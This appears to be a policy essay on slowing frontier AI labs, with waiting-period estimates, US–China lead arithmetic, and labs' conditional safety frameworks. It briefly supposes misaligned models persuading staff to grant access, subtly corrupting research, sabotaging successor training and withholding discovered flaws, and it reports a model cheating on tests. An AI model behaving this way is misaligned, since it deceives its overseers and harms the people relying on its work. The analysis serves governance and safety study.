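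Defenders against misaligned models also have no comparable list of flaws to fix. Mythos Preview could point Mozilla to particular faults in its code, and Mozilla could repair each one for every user at once. A misaligned model might instead persuade an employee to give it access, or do a customer's research slightly wrong for months, and no single repair would prevent either for everyone.

It would also be harder to tell when the buffer had begun. Anthropic could demonstrate hacking ability by having the model build exploits, and outsiders could confirm it with their own tests. Misaligned aims may not show up in tests at all, though some warning signs do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, violate its instructions. Cheating on a test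 is much less serious than trying to take power, but people can now run this model unmonitored, and it has much of the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

Glasswing restricted who could use a model, which does nothing about what the model might do inside the company that built it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that some of the most serious future risks could come from such internal use. A lab that suspected its model of misalignment would also have trouble running a project like Glasswing. Its staff could check the flaws the model reported, but they would also need a way to tell whether it had found others and not reported them. Anthropic's staff couldn't keep up with even the reported flaws.

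With good enough control, the lab could spend its head start studying the misalignment, then tell other developers how it arose and how to look for it. Whoever trained the next open-weight model could try to avoid the same fault, but the lab would have no way to fix copies of other models that people had already downloaded.

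## What slowing the leading labs would buy

A lab that needs more than a few months to study a suspect model can delay its next model by slowing its own work. But if other developers continue at full speed, the lab loses some of its lead every week, and the most capable model may end up with a company that guards it less carefully. Slowing down is much more useful if it also slows the developers trailing the lab.

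In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. The signers asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Dario Amodei then wrote two essays on the subject, and Anthropic delayed training its next model.

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face worried him. Under his proposal, which he calls pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would check that they had.

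Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because labs couldn't have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do go wrong in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Much of that work would rely on control measures.

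In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. He also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up.

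Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, six weeks is 12% to 23% of the lead over China. His estimate of that lead is a little longer than most measured lags for open-weight models, perhaps because he knows what Anthropic has not released.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. A third pointed to other sacrifices described in the essay, such as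 moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. The evaluators whom Anthropic has let into the company should be able to find out how much it gave up.

### How much time the delays would gain

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has estimated the effect of such delays with a computer model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives results for two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

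| Measure | Assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | Other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for research | The wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait before using a new model for research | The wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5–5 months to automated white-collar work |

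Amodei suggested the 60–90 day wait as a starting point for legislation. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly better model to make later models more capable. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version.

Waiting works by interrupting a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces still better ones. A simplified example shows how the delays build up. Suppose a lab needs six months to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, the following models take three months and then one and a half, so new models arrive in months 6, 9 and 10.5. With a two-month wait, the lab has to do the first two months of work after each new model with the older, slower one. The models then arrive in months 6, 10 and 12.5. Each completed wait adds

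delay = wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed),

which is one month here. The third model is two months late because the lab has waited twice. The project's own model is far more detailed, but the same kind of accumulation would explain why its later milestone slips further than its earlier one.

If each new model made research only 10% faster, a two-month wait would set the lab back by less than six days. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues that people who doubt AI will greatly speed up AI research have little reason to oppose a waiting period, since they would expect it to cause little delay.

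Postponing a training run does much less because researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they have, and the delayed model can benefit from those improvements when training starts. In Lifland's figures, each day of waiting delays the later milestone by nearly two days, while each day of postponed pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only an hour or two. He thinks the 2–3 day figure is slightly too low.

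These estimates are medians from wide ranges, and Lifland calls it generous to assume that a wait would cover every small improvement. The estimates also depend on when AI research speeds up. The project's members have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, which would come before either milestone. Nobody can check the model against a past case, because no lab has automated its research.

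The figures also leave out what a lab does with the time it gains. If Anthropic used its six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be far greater than 2–3 days of general delay would suggest. A lab could make the same improvement without delaying anything, but it would have to take people and attention from other work.

A waiting period also helps with control directly, because it keeps the newest model away from the lab's research while the staff test it. The AI Futures Project has suggested that companies might use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would delay when a model could sabotage that research or train its successor to share its aims. The public would probably also get each model before the company used it for research. That would give society more warning, but rivals could copy the model before the lab had gained much from it.

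### Whether followers would slow down too

The AI Futures Project shares Kokotajlo's view that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and weaker models and methods to steal. It estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. That implies China would progress at between a third and two-thirds of its usual speed.

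The newsletter article *America First* notes that some people who make the usual argument against slowing down, that China would overtake the United States, also say that Chinese models owe their progress to American ones. If Chinese labs depend on American labs, they may be able to keep up but not take the lead. The article presents this as speculation. Chinese labs have invented techniques that American labs now use, and nobody has reliably measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American models.

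Much of the testimony about dependence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in it. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy for the company, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that Chinese labs used distillation to stay close behind and make up for a shortage of computing power. He called it a way to "freeload" (Chhabra, 2025). *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic was warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap this way.

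Critics such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, expect that slowing down would just give China the lead. Amodei accepts part of this objection. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?*. If they slowed down more, Chinese projects could pull ahead, take the alignment risks that American companies had avoided and gain the means to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard replies that it is unclear what a lead consists of, since one country could have the best model while the other uses AI in more of its factories. He also warns that if America gained an overwhelming lead, China might act before that lead became permanent.

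The effect of slowing down on a lab's control measures depends on how much followers rely on leaders. Suppose the leading labs would reach some dangerous level of capability in month 12 and followers in month 18. The leaders then slow down and reach it six months later, in month 18.

| Situation | Leaders reach the level | Followers reach it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | Month 12 | Month 18 | 6 months |
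| Leaders slow down, followers are independent | Month 18 | Month 18 | None |
| Leaders slow down, followers lose half as much time | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months |
| Leaders slow down, followers lose as much time | Month 18 | Month 24 | 6 months |

If leaders with a six-month lead slow down by six months, the world gets six more months before anyone has the dangerous model, no matter when the slowdown happens. If followers progress independently, the leaders lose their entire head start. The leading lab could study weaker models for longer, but it would have no time alone with the dangerous one. If it slowed by more than six months, a follower would have the dangerous model first. With the same six-month lead, the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year to catch up would mean that followers lose half as much time as the leaders.

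When the leaders slow down, even a follower that depends heavily on them can keep copying the models already on sale. It might therefore catch up and then stall, so its dependence protects the leaders better against being overtaken than against being caught. Blocking distillation slows followers at first, but any progress they still make comes from their own work, so slowing the leaders after that would hold followers back less. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks Chinese companies have already begun to fall behind because distillation has become harder, but offers no measurements.

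Leading labs could also release models more slowly while continuing to improve them in private. *America First* suggests that this could preserve the American lead, since followers would have less to copy. It would also make lab-level control more important than any other way of slowing down would. The most capable models would keep improving quickly but exist only inside a few companies, where fewer outsiders could notice a problem.

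The risk of theft strengthens the case for slowing down. The AI Futures Project notes that if a company raced to superhuman AI without better security, China might steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while rapidly improving security might give companies a larger lead when it mattered most, but only if security improved enough.

### Years of delay and an agreement with China

Slowing down at home might reduce the risk of an AI takeover a good deal but still leave it very high. In an illustrative example, the AI Futures Project supposes that going from automated coding to AI better than top experts at full speed would take a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. In the same example, strict rules on risk could let the United States cut that risk to about 40% and stay ahead of China. The project is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the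 difficulty of alignment.

Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years. He and his colleagues don't think people are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research. The American lead is much shorter than the time needed, so the extra years would probably have to come from an agreement with China. The project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

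Amodei is more optimistic about what careful companies can achieve. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it, but agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

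The two sides differ less over an international agreement than over what to do without one. Amodei included global coordination in his September plan, and Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Their main disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If it needs one or two more years, the existing lead could cover much of that time, especially if followers also slowed down, but no plausible lead would cover ten years. The AI Futures Project thinks a domestic slowdown can gain about a year at most, while an agreement could gain years or even decades.

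The early signs were mixed. China's commerce ministry criticised the September essay, which had also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). It is hard to ask a rival to slow down while trying to hold it back by other means, though Amodei thinks the export controls are what make it safe for democracies to wait. Later that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful but wouldn't verify that anyone had stopped training.

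### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

A company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors has a reason not to stop alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the example of a lab that expects an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops AI quickly itself, but only 60% if somebody else does. Several labs could each believe this about themselves, and all of them would keep going.

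This reasoning now appears in companies' policies on severe risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) used to commit the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since a rewrite in February, it has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason, given in the introduction, is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In early December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current.

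*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic now recommends, for the whole industry, security good enough to stop routine operations by leading state hacking agencies. It still promises to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model able to automate its research or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, this promise will seldom apply. Anthropic can still pause at other times, and the six-week delay shows that it sometimes chooses to slow down.

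Anthropic's own plans under the policy, which don't depend on what rivals do, include keeping records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. The policy's stricter, industry-wide recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems won't carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the chance of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it, and how much assurance is enough before going ahead can depend partly on what other developers are doing. If Anthropic ever relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

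The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a more explicit clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation for managing the most serious risks, but by August it was preparing another version. It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

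Semafor reported that Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive had both suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

Open-weight releases could trigger clauses like OpenAI's, because a developer that publishes a model with dangerous hacking skills and weak safeguards has arguably released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It makes some sense for a lab to relax its safeguards against misuse in response, because a filter on its own product prevents less harm if criminals can download the same ability.

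The argument doesn't carry over to control, because a lab still has to guard its own copy whatever its rivals release. But a framework may not separate safeguards against misuse from safeguards against misalignment. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, hacking ability was the only category in the 2025 version that triggered safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI relaxed its requirements for that category because a rival had published a capable hacking model, it could weaken control for a reason that applies only to misuse. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, as long as the people applying it consider what the model could do inside the company.

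When safeguards are conditional, the value of each lab's control also depends on how other labs respond. Suppose two labs each have a 2% risk of disaster with good control and a 10% risk without it, and the risks are independent. If both keep their controls, the total risk is about 4%. If one abandons control, the total rises to 11.8%. If the other then loosens its own safeguards in response, raising its risk to 5%, the total reaches 14.5%. The first lab's control therefore reduces the total risk by nearly 8 percentage points by itself, and by about 10.5 once the other lab's reaction is included.

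The same dependence can make safeguards stronger. GovAI reports that Anthropic has promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at similar cost. A lab that developed a cheap and effective way to monitor its models could therefore improve control at Anthropic as well as internally. Other labs would need to know about the method, which is a reason to publish at least its results.

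A law could replace these conditional promises with the same requirements for every American lab. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was ahead when it proposed slowing down.

The form of the law would affect how much labs invested in control. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that present an unacceptable risk. A lab with better monitoring could then show that its risk was lower and go ahead sooner, which would give it a commercial reason to improve its monitoring. The AI Futures Project once considered this kind of rule ideal, but now thinks it is the wrong way to start. It prefers caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research, because regulators can check computing power more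 easily than risk. A cap would not reward labs for controlling their models well, because it would slow careful and careless labs equally.
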